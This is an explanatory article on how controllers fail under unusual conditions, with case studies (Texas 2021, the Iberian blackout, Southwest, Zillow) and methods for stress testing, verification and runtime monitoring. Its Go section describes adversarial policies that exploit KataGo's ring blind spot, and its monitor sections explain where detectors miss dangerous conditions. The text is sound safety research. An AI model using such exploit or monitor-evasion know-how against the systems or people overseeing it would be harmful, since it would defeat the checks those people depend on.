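A grid's frequency falls when generation is below demand. In the early hours of 15 February it fell so far that operators had nine minutes before protective relays would disconnect another 17 GW of generation, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. The operators disconnected more customers, and the frequency rose out of the danger zone after a little over four minutes.

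Some of these power cuts may have made the shortage worse. According to FERC and NERC, most of the gas facilities they surveyed had no protection from deliberate disconnection, so cutting their power could reduce the fuel supply to power plants. Power outages of all kinds accounted for 21.5% of the fall in gas production. But they already accounted for 18% on 14 February, a day that included only part of the deliberate cuts, so those cuts were probably not the main cause of the fall.

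Across Texas and the neighbouring regions, freezing caused 44% of generator outages and fuel problems caused 31%. Of the freeze-related outages, 81% happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit. A planner who predicted the temperature perfectly but trusted the stated limits could therefore still have expected far too much generation. Wind may explain part of the gap, because it cools equipment faster than still air at the same temperature, and FERC and NERC recommended that owners allow for it. But 26 units in Texas had no winter plan. FERC and NERC estimate that protecting turbine blades, sensors and the thin pipes that feed the sensors could have cut the capacity lost to freezing in Texas by 67%.

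Texas had also been this cold before. Dallas and Houston had colder days in 1983, and Houston's coldest winter on record was in 1989. Cold weather also disabled many plants in 2011, 2014 and 2018. The 2014 event took out 19.5 GW across Texas and the central and eastern states, and the 2018 event took out 15.8 GW in the south-central states. For 2011, FERC and NERC give both 14.7 GW and 29.7 GW, apparently because they counted different things. FERC and NERC had recommended better winter preparation after earlier events, but many owners had not acted on the advice.

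Texas also had few ways to import power. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid to the north, had an average of 20 GW out of service, or 43% of its estimated peak demand, compared with 44% in Texas. Yet it cut at most 2.7 GW of demand, for about four hours in total, because it could draw on regions to the east where the weather was milder. ERCOT's links to other grids can carry only slightly more than 1 GW.

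Distribution shift therefore explains only part of the disaster. Demand went well beyond what ERCOT's forecast allowed for, but lost supply was the larger problem. More than a third of the outages across the region came from generating units that froze at temperatures their owners had said they could withstand, after a decade of warnings.

### The winters since

Texas made winter protection compulsory after the 2021 storm Uri, and ERCOT had carried out 4,079 inspections by October 2025, according to Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*. Outages in Texas peaked above 30 GW in 2021. In three storms in 2024 and 2025, outages at plants other than wind and solar stayed between about 8 and 10 GW.

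The Texas grid's next big test was Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports no energy emergency and no systemwide outages, but demand was lower than forecast because many schools and businesses closed and cloud kept some areas warmer.

FERC and NERC reviewed the 2025–26 storms nationwide. FERC announced in September 2026 that outages were smaller than in earlier winter storms but comparable to those of January 2025. The sharp fall that Howland reported must therefore be relative to storms before 2025. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, unplanned outages in the eastern grid reached 90.5 GW and operators in the Southeast cut 5.4 GW of demand. In January 2025, combined outages in the eastern and Texas grids peaked at 71 GW, and NERC reports that no operator had to cut demand.

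The new rules probably helped, but the evidence is mixed. FERC also credits emergency orders that made extra generation available. NERC (2025) found that only about 3% of winter capacity was under a plan to correct cold-weather problems, yet forced outages in the winter of 2024–25 were consistent with those of earlier winters. Fern was also a close call outside Texas. Power Magazine reports that operators declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the highest level, and that NERC's chief executive called the storm "a near-miss event".

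The new design standard also depends on a short record. Each generator owner must find the temperature that marks the coldest 0.2% of winter hours at its site since January 2000. These hours average about four per winter, but they come in clusters. Knoxville, Tennessee, spent about 25 hours below this temperature during Winter Storm Elliott. The record also leaves out the freezes of 1983 and 1989. Brad Burns of EPRI, an electric power research institute, treats the standard as a minimum and warns that plants may have to keep running in colder weather.

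Some owners have dealt with the shared dependence on gas. At the Talbot plant in Georgia, Oglethorpe Power planned to convert four gas turbines to burn diesel as well, and to keep enough fuel on site to run them at full output for about 70 hours. Texas had to cut power for nearly three days in 2021, so that much fuel would have roughly covered the worst period.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

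At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power because the voltage rose too high. This was Europe's first blackout of that kind. A 49-member panel investigated it, and ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the findings in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

Grid operators control voltage with reactive power, which is power that flows back and forth within each cycle of alternating current without doing any net work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line does both. For each of its three phases, the net amount it supplies is roughly

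ωCV² − ωLI²

V is the voltage, I the current, C and L the line's capacitance and inductance, and ω the frequency multiplied by 2π. A lightly loaded line carries little current, so it supplies reactive power and pushes the voltage up. The higher voltage then increases the first term, by about 10% for a 5% rise, so other equipment has to absorb more reactive power.

A generator can do this by feedback, absorbing more reactive power as the voltage rises. But many Spanish wind and solar plants followed a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power Q in a constant ratio to the useful power P:

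Q = rP

This rule does not depend on voltage. Suppose r is 0.2 and a solar farm produces 100 MW. The farm absorbs 20 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power. If its owner halves the output because electricity prices have fallen, it absorbs only 10 Mvar and the voltage rises. If the voltage gets so high that the farm's protection disconnects it to save its equipment, the farm absorbs nothing. The voltage then rises further for neighbouring plants, which makes them more likely to disconnect too.

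Earlier that day, power had been oscillating across the European grid. The French and Spanish operators damped the oscillations with an agreed procedure, which also reduced the load on some lines and so raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. Voltage had dipped during the oscillations, so Spanish operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, only about 58% of reactor capacity was in use. Staff had to switch the rest by hand, and they had no time to do so once the disconnections began:

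| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are all open |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

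The first of these losses began with a generator's transformer. The last time comes from Power Magazine. The whole collapse took 27 seconds.

Conventional power stations could have absorbed more reactive power, but their rules were weak too. The stations had to follow the requested level at least 75% of the time, with no set response time and no financial penalty for missing the target. A station could therefore miss its target for an average of six hours a day and still comply, even if those were the hours when voltage was hardest to control. ENTSO-E found that some stations did not meet even this requirement, though some of these may have had exemptions.

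Spain also ran its grid with little margin. Its voltage limit on the main network was 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so its normal operating range came close to the level at which plants disconnect. Many plants had protection settings that differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid.

The automatic defence plan then disconnected customers, as it would in a shortage of generation. This could not stop the blackout, because the cause was overvoltage. Disconnecting customers helps restore the frequency, but it can also reduce the load on lines and so raise the voltage. A fallback designed for one kind of failure may be useless or even harmful in another.

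The weak points in the Iberian blackout were fixed rules, badly chosen settings and switches that people had to operate. ENTSO-E's panel did not blame a learned controller. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel described a typical spring day, with wind and solar output following its usual pattern. The grid still failed in a way that the defence plan did not allow for.

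A slower shift may still have contributed to the blackout. A fixed power factor does little harm when a few plants use it and many others regulate voltage. It becomes more dangerous as the plants using it come to provide a large share of supply, and years of running safely under the rule don't reveal that growing danger.

Power Magazine reports that the panel's simulations showed that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. According to pv magazine, ENTSO-E made 22 recommendations, including replacing fixed power factors with active voltage control, setting a common voltage limit of 420 kilovolts and making load shedding adapt to the situation. The panel could not explain some of the disconnections because data was missing.

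### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Software did play a direct part in the collapse of Southwest Airlines' schedule during Winter Storm Elliott. An airline assigns crews by solving an optimisation problem. Each possible sequence of flights p has a cost cₚ, and xₚ is 1 if a crew works that sequence and 0 if not:

minimise the sum of cₚxₚ

subject to the sequences chosen covering every flight exactly once

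Every sequence must also respect legal limits on working hours. After a disruption, crew-recovery software solves a smaller version of the problem for the flights and crews affected. The software needs data on where each crew is and how long that crew has been on duty.

Extreme cold at Denver and Chicago Midway, two of Southwest's busiest airports, slowed de-icing and ground work, and the airline cancelled many flights at short notice. Andrew Watterson, Southwest's chief operating officer, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the recovery software was built to solve upcoming problems, not to repair assignments for flights whose departure times had already passed. Cancellations came faster than staff could process them, so the software's records of where crews were went out of date. Schedulers had to work manually, and crews waited on the phone for hours to report where they were.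 Southwest often had aircraft and crews available but could not match them legally.

A simple model shows how a backlog like this can outlast the storm. Suppose schedulers and software together can process 300 crew changes an hour, and normal operations generate 200. If the storm leaves a backlog of 2,000 changes, it should clear in 20 hours. But some of the answers will be based on old information and will fail, and each failure creates another change. If a fraction r of answers fail, the backlog changes each hour by

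200 − 300(1 − r)

When r is above one third, the backlog keeps growing even in perfect weather. At r = 0.5, it grows by 50 an hour. Cutting the schedule by two thirds reduces new changes to 67 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by 83 an hour and clears in a day. Southwest flew only about a third of its schedule for several days to reset the network. Requests for human help from Waymo's driverless taxis piled up in a similar way during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025.

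Southwest cancelled more than 16,700 flights between 21 and 31 December, according to its annual report, and estimated the cost at about $800 million before tax in that quarter. The US Department of Transportation later imposed a $140 million penalty on the airline over how it treated passengers.

The distribution shift here was in the number of changes, which far exceeded what the software and its staff could handle. The optimisation method itself may have been sound. Ground equipment failed first, and management had reason to expect trouble. The pilots' union told the same Senate committee that it had warned for years about the crew-scheduling systems, and Southwest had cancelled about 2,000 flights in a smaller breakdown in October 2021. After the larger breakdown, the airline bought more de-icing equipment and had the software updated to handle past flights.

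### Zillow Offers, 2021

Of these cases, Zillow's is the most like a learned model failing under distribution shift. Its Zillow Offers business bought houses, made light repairs and tried to resell them within a few months. To set an offer, it forecast the resale price and subtracted its costs and a target profit.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032. In November it announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter, and the house-buying business lost about $881 million before tax over the year. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

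Errors about individual houses average out over thousands of purchases, but an error about the whole market affects every purchase at once, as a storm affects every delivery route. If a company buys 10,000 houses at $350,000 each, misjudging the market by 5% costs it $175 million.

Sellers also choose which offers to accept. If each offer equals the true value plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and sellers know the true value and accept only offers above it, the buyer overpays by 0.8σ on average. With σ = 7%, that is 5.6%, or $19,600 a house. This is the optimiser's curse again, except that the sellers do the selecting. Zillow's fees and target profit would have offset some of the loss.

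Earlier in 2021, house prices had risen faster than Zillow forecast, and the company earned more than planned on each house. Price growth then slowed over the summer, and this fairly modest change was enough to turn the profit into a loss.

Management increased Zillow's exposure. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives, worried about falling behind a rival, had pushed to raise offers above the pricing system's figures to win more houses. A shortage of workers also delayed repairs, so Zillow had to hold houses longer. If forecasting errors build up like a random walk, holding a house for six months instead of three raises their standard deviation by 41%. A better forecast would have helped, as would buying fewer houses until the forecasts had proved accurate in a slowing market.

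### What case evidence cannot show

Investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so they seldom learn how common the same weaknesses are in systems that kept working. Suppose operators had ignored a warning about their equipment at 80% of the grids that failed. If operators had also ignored similar warnings at 80% of the grids that never failed, this habit would not distinguish the two groups. Investigators would have to inspect the grids that never failed just as carefully to find out.

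Near misses would help, but operators rarely publish them in detail. Fern is an exception because the emergency declarations were public. Successes are even harder to count. If an optimised schedule keeps a grid running on an evening when a simpler one would have failed, nobody holds an inquiry, and the benefit does not appear in any collection of failures.

None of these cases had a second controller running the same system under the same conditions. Other airlines flew through Winter Storm Elliott and most recovered sooner than Southwest, but they had different networks and fewer flights at the worst-hit airports. Opendoor, Zillow's main rival, kept buying houses after Zillow stopped, which made Zillow's forecasts look unusually poor. A year later, as the market turned, Opendoor wrote down its houses by $573 million in one quarter. Comparing the two companies in 2021 alone would have made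 Opendoor's method look better than it was.

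## Searching for rare failures before deployment

Before a controller goes into use, engineers can look for failures in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) brings together methods from several fields in one framework for this kind of testing.

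### Why plain simulation is slow

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is Monte Carlo simulation: draw the disturbances at random, run the simulator many times and count the failures. If failures have a true probability p, the share of n independent runs that fail has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(pn))

To reach a relative error of r, the engineer therefore needs

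n = (1 − p)/(pr²)

Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes 1,000,000/0.01, or 100 million, runs. At one second per run, a single processor would need more than three years. The runs would contain about 100 failures, and the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of that number. A controller that fails a tenth as often needs ten times as many runs for the same relative error.

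It takes fewer runs to show only that the failure rate is below one in a million. By the rule of three, three million runs without a failure are enough.

### Making dangerous conditions common

Importance sampling avoids most of this work. The engineer simulates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then corrects for it. If a condition x has probability p(x) in reality and q(x) in the simulation, a failure under that condition counts as

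w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

failures instead of one. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of runs.

Suppose a drone meets a strong gust on one landing in 10,000. It crashes on 1% of those landings and never otherwise, so its crash rate is one in a million. The engineer simulates a strong gust on half of all landings, so each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 have a strong gust and 100 end in a crash. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million. Its relative error is again about 10%, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

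The engineer has to know which conditions are dangerous, though. Suppose ice also blocks the drone's height sensor on one landing in 100,000, and half of those landings end in a crash, which raises the true crash rate to six in a million. An engineer who has not thought of ice simulates it only as often as it really occurs. In about 19 experiments out of 20, the 20,000 runs contain no icing crash without a strong gust, and the engineer still reports one in a million, give or take 10%. In the remaining experiment, a single icing crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many experiments, but an engineer normally does only one.

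Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that a sampling distribution aimed at only one of two failure regions can give an estimate that is far too low while its measured error looks acceptable. For example, suppose a system fails when a disturbance that follows a standard bell curve is above 4 or below −3. An engineer who samples around 4 will almost certainly report a failure rate of one in 32,000, when the true rate is one in 720.

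Their remedy is to train a classifier on a first batch of runs, use it to draw a region that contains every failure, and sample around the most likely points in that region. This gives an upper bound on the failure rate, which remains valid but becomes looser if the classifier is poor. The bound holds only if making a disturbance larger never turns a failure into a success. A drone would violate this condition if it failed in light icing but succeeded in heavy icing because it switched to a backup sensor.

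Many methods search for dangerous conditions automatically, starting from near-failures and shifting the sampling distribution towards actual failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the estimates become less stable when there are several separate failure regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) used a mixture of sampling distributions to accurately estimate failure rates between one in 100 and one in 100,000. When each simulator run takes a lot of computation, engineers can fit an approximation that takes less and use it to decide where to sample, as in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026).

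### Approaching a failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks one very small probability into several larger ones:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

Each level marks how close a run came to failing. For the drone, the levels could be six increasing touchdown speeds, with the drone crashing above the sixth. If one landing in ten is faster than the first speed, one in ten of those is faster than the second, and so on through the sixth, the crash rate is one in a million.

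The engineer simulates a batch of landings and keeps the 10% that hit the ground hardest. To make the next batch, the engineer reruns these with slightly different gusts and discards any run that lands more softly than the softest landing kept. Repeating this eventually produces crashes. If the runs in each batch were independent, six batches of 5,400, or 32,400 runs in total, would estimate the crash probability with a relative error of 10%.

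*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) uses a version of splitting that chooses the levels as it runs. The engineer does not have to guess where the failures lie, and the method can find several kinds of failure, but it can also miss one. If a blocked height sensor causes crashes but no milder hard landings, the early levels will keep only landings in gusts, and all the later copies will be made from those. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting, too, can underestimate the failure rate without any visible sign.

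### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, turn the search into a reinforcement learning problem. At each step an algorithm chooses the disturbance, such as another pilot's next turn, and over many simulated runs it learns which choices lead to a failure. Its reward for a run is

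log p(x₀) + log p(x₁) + … + R if the run ends in a failure

log p(x₀) + log p(x₁) + … − d if it does not

where p(xₜ) is the probability density of the disturbance at step t, R is a bonus and d is the distance by which the run missed a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most probable one gets the highest reward. Without the logarithms the search could return useless answers, because an oncoming driver can always swerve into a car at the last moment. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failures.

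Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X is an optimised controller whose designers computed its advice by minimising an expected cost in a probabilistic model of encounters. Its predecessor, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand.

The team counted a near-collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near-collisions in 18 of them. It also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Plain simulation of the two-aircraft encounters, with the same computing time as the search, found none. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the team started from positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the algorithm then chose the pilots'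 manoeuvres.

In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond, so the pilot told to climb was below the other aircraft by the time they began. Others occurred only when a pilot first did the opposite of what ACAS X advised, which real pilots rarely do. In encounters between three aircraft, the search found a design flaw. The aircraft coordinated in pairs, so all three could receive conflicting messages and end up flying at the same vertical rate, getting closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the flaw and were working on it.

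Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They found such encounters from 10 of 2,700 starting positions, and encounters in which only TCAS failed from 22. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Tuning for ordinary encounters therefore made some rare ones worse, but the optimised system was safer overall. In a set of 75 million simulated encounters, ACAS X had 17% fewer near-collisions than TCAS, and in another set it alerted about half as often.

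Engineers now also use the method on cars and ships. In Sitorus and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm steers several ships towards one that has a collision-avoidance system, and its reward discourages abrupt turns that a real ship would not make. Because the algorithm can't observe the simulator's full state, it uses a neural network with a memory of earlier observations. Sitorus and colleagues could also reuse the trained algorithm on a different version of the collision-avoidance system.

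For self-driving cars, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generative model to produce sensor errors that cause collisions at a junction. A follow-up, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), gives such errors to the planner while the car is driving. In simulation, the planner failed significantly less often than a standard driving rule and caused fewer delays.

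### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Researchers have searched for failures, however unlikely, in a program that plays the board game Go. The program, KataGo, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat it. KataGo did not change during this training, and the opponents could query its neural network to predict its moves.

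The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. Training it took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against premature passing, this opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained another opponent, using 14% of KataGo's training computation, and it found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The opponent won 97% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even when searching ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on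 a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Yet amateurs can beat this opponent. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new opponents against each:

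| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games lost to the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None (Wang and colleagues) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Every opponent in the table won with some form of the ring. To a human, the new rings were hardly different from the old ones and no harder to defend against. The program that had gone through nine rounds lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained on, but it did not learn to defend against the ring in general.

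The defences did make attacks harder. Training the opponent that won 42% of games took 26% of the computation used to train the defended program. Another opponent took less than 5% and won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that combines two designs and loses to the original ring attack much less often than the 70% baseline. Tseng and colleagues consider this network more robust but still vulnerable.

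### Chance and choice

People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. The ring must have been very rare in ordinary games, so it hardly affected KataGo's average results. A controller that fails in about one in a billion random draws of the weather will fail every time against an opponent who can choose the conditions.

A failure rate from Monte Carlo simulation therefore applies only to disturbances that arise by chance. Most disturbances in air traffic do, since other pilots are not trying to collide. For a controller that hackers can reach or traders can profit from, the high loss rates in Go are a better guide. Some disturbances fall in between, as when Zillow's sellers chose which offers to accept without studying its pricing model.

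### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, but they acknowledge that one may still have been possible. The Go experiments show that an unsuccessful search can be misleading. The opponents from rounds five, six and eight of the nine rounds won relatively few games, so the programs they faced looked robust, but the opponent from the last round then beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier opponents had got stuck during training.

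A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence if the engineer can show that no failure could lie between the tested conditions. Suppose the drone's clearance from a wall changes by at most 0.5 metres for each 1 metre per second change in gust speed. If the engineer tests gusts at intervals of 2 metres per second across the range, every gust in the range is within 1 metre per second of a tested one. If the clearance was more than 0.5 metres in every test, no gust in the range can cause a collision.

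The number of runs this argument requires grows quickly with the number of disturbances. Testing every combination of ten values for each of six disturbances takes a million runs, and with 20 disturbances it takes 10²⁰. The engineer also needs to know how fast the clearance can change, which is difficult to work out for a neural network whose actions may change abruptly. When no such argument is available, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends testing the hardest tasks first and, if these reveal no failures, spreading the remaining tests evenly.

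Even perfect coverage applies only to events that the simulator can produce. A grid simulator that doesn't model voltage could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout. Wrong probabilities also mislead a search. If a simulator treats breakdowns at gas plants as independent, a search can find the loss of ten plants at once, but will rate it as extremely unlikely and rank other failures above it. A search can also exploit a simulator's quirks, as a learned policy can, and return failures that would not happen in reality. Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the early traffic alerts that pilots get, so it made some sudden manoeuvres seem more likely than they are.

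### Proving that a controller is safe

Formal verification replaces tests with a proof that covers every condition in a stated set. For a controller, the usual method is reachability analysis. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the plant could reach one step later, and repeats this for a chosen number of steps. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the controller is safe for that many steps.

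The sets are usually larger than necessary, and the excess builds up. Suppose the deviation x of a robot arm lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and a network subtracts half of it at each step. The true range after one step is 0.4 to 0.6. A simple verifier uses only the action's range, which is also 0.4 to 0.6, and ignores how the action depends on x. It therefore pairs the smallest x with the largest action and the largest x with the smallest action, which gives 0.2 to 0.8. Its range becomes 1.5 times as wide at every step. After ten steps it is 23 wide, while the true range is 0.0004 wide. Better verifiers track how the action depends on x, but *Vancomycert* (2026) notes that compounding errors still limit this approach to a finite number of steps.

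The network is also hard to analyse. In a common design, each neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output that changes linearly with its input. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is linear and easy to check. But a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers calculate bounds that rule out most patterns and then split the rest into cases. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using one of the leading verifiers for control problems. Verifiers work best on small networks and simple plants, whereas a search needs only a simulator.

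Proving properties of the network alone is easier, but does not show that the plant stays safe when the network controls it. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) cites a 2022 study that analysed the network and the aircraft together. According to its title, that study found an early neural-network version of ACAS Xu, the ACAS X variant for drones, to be unsafe.

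To guarantee safety indefinitely, engineers can first prove that a set of permitted actions keeps the plant safe, and then verify that the network always chooses from that set. *Vancomycert* describes earlier work that did this for aircraft collision avoidance. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses failed proofs to find where a controller needs correcting, builds in the corrections and verifies the result.

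A proof still relies on a model of the plant and a stated range of disturbances, so it can fail in practice if either is wrong. Testing can help measure this risk. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) used rare-event sampling to examine how sensitive a formally verified system was to a shift in conditions.

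## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and switching to a fallback

No search finds every failure before deployment, so engineers also add a monitor that compares conditions during operation with those the controller was designed for. If they differ too much, a decision rule switches control to a fallback, such as a simpler controller, a safe stop or a human operator. Another rule switches control back when conditions return to normal. A weakness in any of these steps can make the others useless.

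### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor measures how far a new measurement z lies from the training data. If μ is the average of the training data and Σ holds their variances and covariances, the Mahalanobis distance d is given by

d² = (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)

This distance accounts for which measurements normally move together. Suppose a heating controller's records show a correlation of −0.9 between temperature and demand. If demand is 1.5 standard deviations above average on a day that is 1.5 standard deviations colder than average, d is 1.5, which is unremarkable. If the day is instead 1.5 standard deviations warmer than average, the same demand gives a d of 6.7. A distance that large would occur less than once in a billion days if the data followed a bell curve.

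Camera images contain too many pixels for this calculation, so engineers first use a neural network to compress each image into a short list of numbers. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, did this for simulated robots that walk or run using camera images. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of normal cases, the monitor caught more than 95% of cases in which the robot's torso was heavier than in training, including weights not used to set up the monitor.

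However, a condition can be dangerous without looking unusual. In another of Zhao's tests, with a cruder monitor, weaker motors cut the walking robot's score to 62, compared with 935 on a slippery floor, yet the monitor classed 46% of the moments with weak motors as normal.

Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their actions. The networks learn similar answers where data are plentiful, but may disagree where data are sparse. If five networks propose steering angles between 1.9 and 2.1 degrees, the situation is probably familiar, but if the angles range from −8 to 12 degrees, it probably isn't. However, networks trained on the same data can share a mistake. The copies of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones all had the same gap in their data, so agreement between them would not have meant that their forecasts of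 strong cyclones were reliable.

A third kind of monitor uses a model of the plant to predict the next state at each step, then records the difference between the prediction and the measurement. This can reveal changes that are invisible to a camera, such as a worn motor in a robot. Suppose the error normally averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, and wear shifts the average to 0.5. A single error reveals almost nothing about the shift, but the average of 100 independent errors has a standard error of 0.1, which makes the shift obvious. Collecting 100 errors at ten measurements a second takes ten seconds, and by then the robot may already be in an unsafe state. The monitor also can't detect the wear while the robot stands still, because a worn motor causes no prediction error then.

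### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one condition in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 99% of unfamiliar conditions but also raises an alarm on 1% of familiar ones. In a million checks, it catches 99 of the 100 unfamiliar conditions and raises 9,999 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms are right. In general, the share of correct alarms is

pr/(pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the frequency of unfamiliar conditions, r the share of them that the monitor catches and f the false-alarm rate. With Zhao's figures of 95% and 5%, and the same p, only one alarm in about 530 would be right.

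Catching every unfamiliar condition would hardly raise the share of alarms that are right. For half of them to be right, f has to fall to about 0.01%. If the monitor's errors were independent, waiting for two alarms in a row would achieve this and reduce r only to 98%. But the errors are seldom independent. For example, low sun that confuses a camera now will probably still confuse it a tenth of a second later.

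Engineers can set f using records of normal operation, for example by conformal calibration. They can't measure r for conditions that nobody has seen.

A monitor whose alarms are correct 1% of the time may still be good enough, depending on what the alarms trigger. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile if a correct one prevents more than about 100 times the harm that a false one causes. Slowing a delivery robot for a few seconds could easily meet this condition, but stopping a car in traffic may not. An operator who gets 100 false alarms for every real one may also start to ignore them all.

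### A simple controller in reserve

A control system can decide when to switch by checking whether its fallback could still rescue the plant, without judging whether conditions are unusual. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, works this way. A complex controller normally runs the plant, while a simple, verified controller stands by. Engineers work out in advance the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the plant within its limits. Before each action, a decision module checks that the plant will still be in that region afterwards. If it might not be, the simple controller takes over. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has a new flight-control program and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

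Suppose a learned policy is flying a drone towards a wall at 8 metres per second. The simple controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so stopping from a speed of v takes v²/8 metres. The decision module runs every 0.1 seconds. In that time, the drone could accelerate to 8.4 metres per second under the learned policy and cover 0.82 metres, after which braking would take 8.82 metres. The simple controller therefore has to take over when the wall is less than 9.64 metres away, even if the learned policy was about to turn.

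The guarantee depends on how strongly the drone is assumed to brake. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared, a drone that has used up its whole allowance hits the wall at 4.2 metres per second. Engineers could assume the weaker braking and switch at 12.6 metres. That protects the drone in a tailwind, but interrupts the learned policy more often in calm air. If both controllers rely on the same distance sensor, a faulty reading can also make the backup fail.

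Returning control to the learned policy needs a separate rule. If the drone switched back as soon as it was 9.65 metres from the wall, it could keep alternating between the two controllers. A designer can prevent this by requiring a distance of, say, 15 metres before the learned policy resumes.

### Filtering individual actions

A safety filter changes only the unsafe actions and leaves the rest alone. The most common kind uses a control barrier function b, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. Schoellig and colleagues give the condition that each action must meet:

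b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x))

Here f is the model of the plant, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. Of the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's output. For example, if α(r) = 0.1r, b can fall by at most a tenth of its value in one step, so it never becomes negative.

Suppose a warehouse cart sets its speed v every 0.1 seconds, and b is its distance from a wall in metres. One step reduces b by 0.1v, so the condition becomes v ≤ b. If the policy outputs 3 metres per second when the cart is 2 metres from the wall, the filter reduces the speed to 2 metres per second. At half a metre, the limit is 0.5 metres per second.

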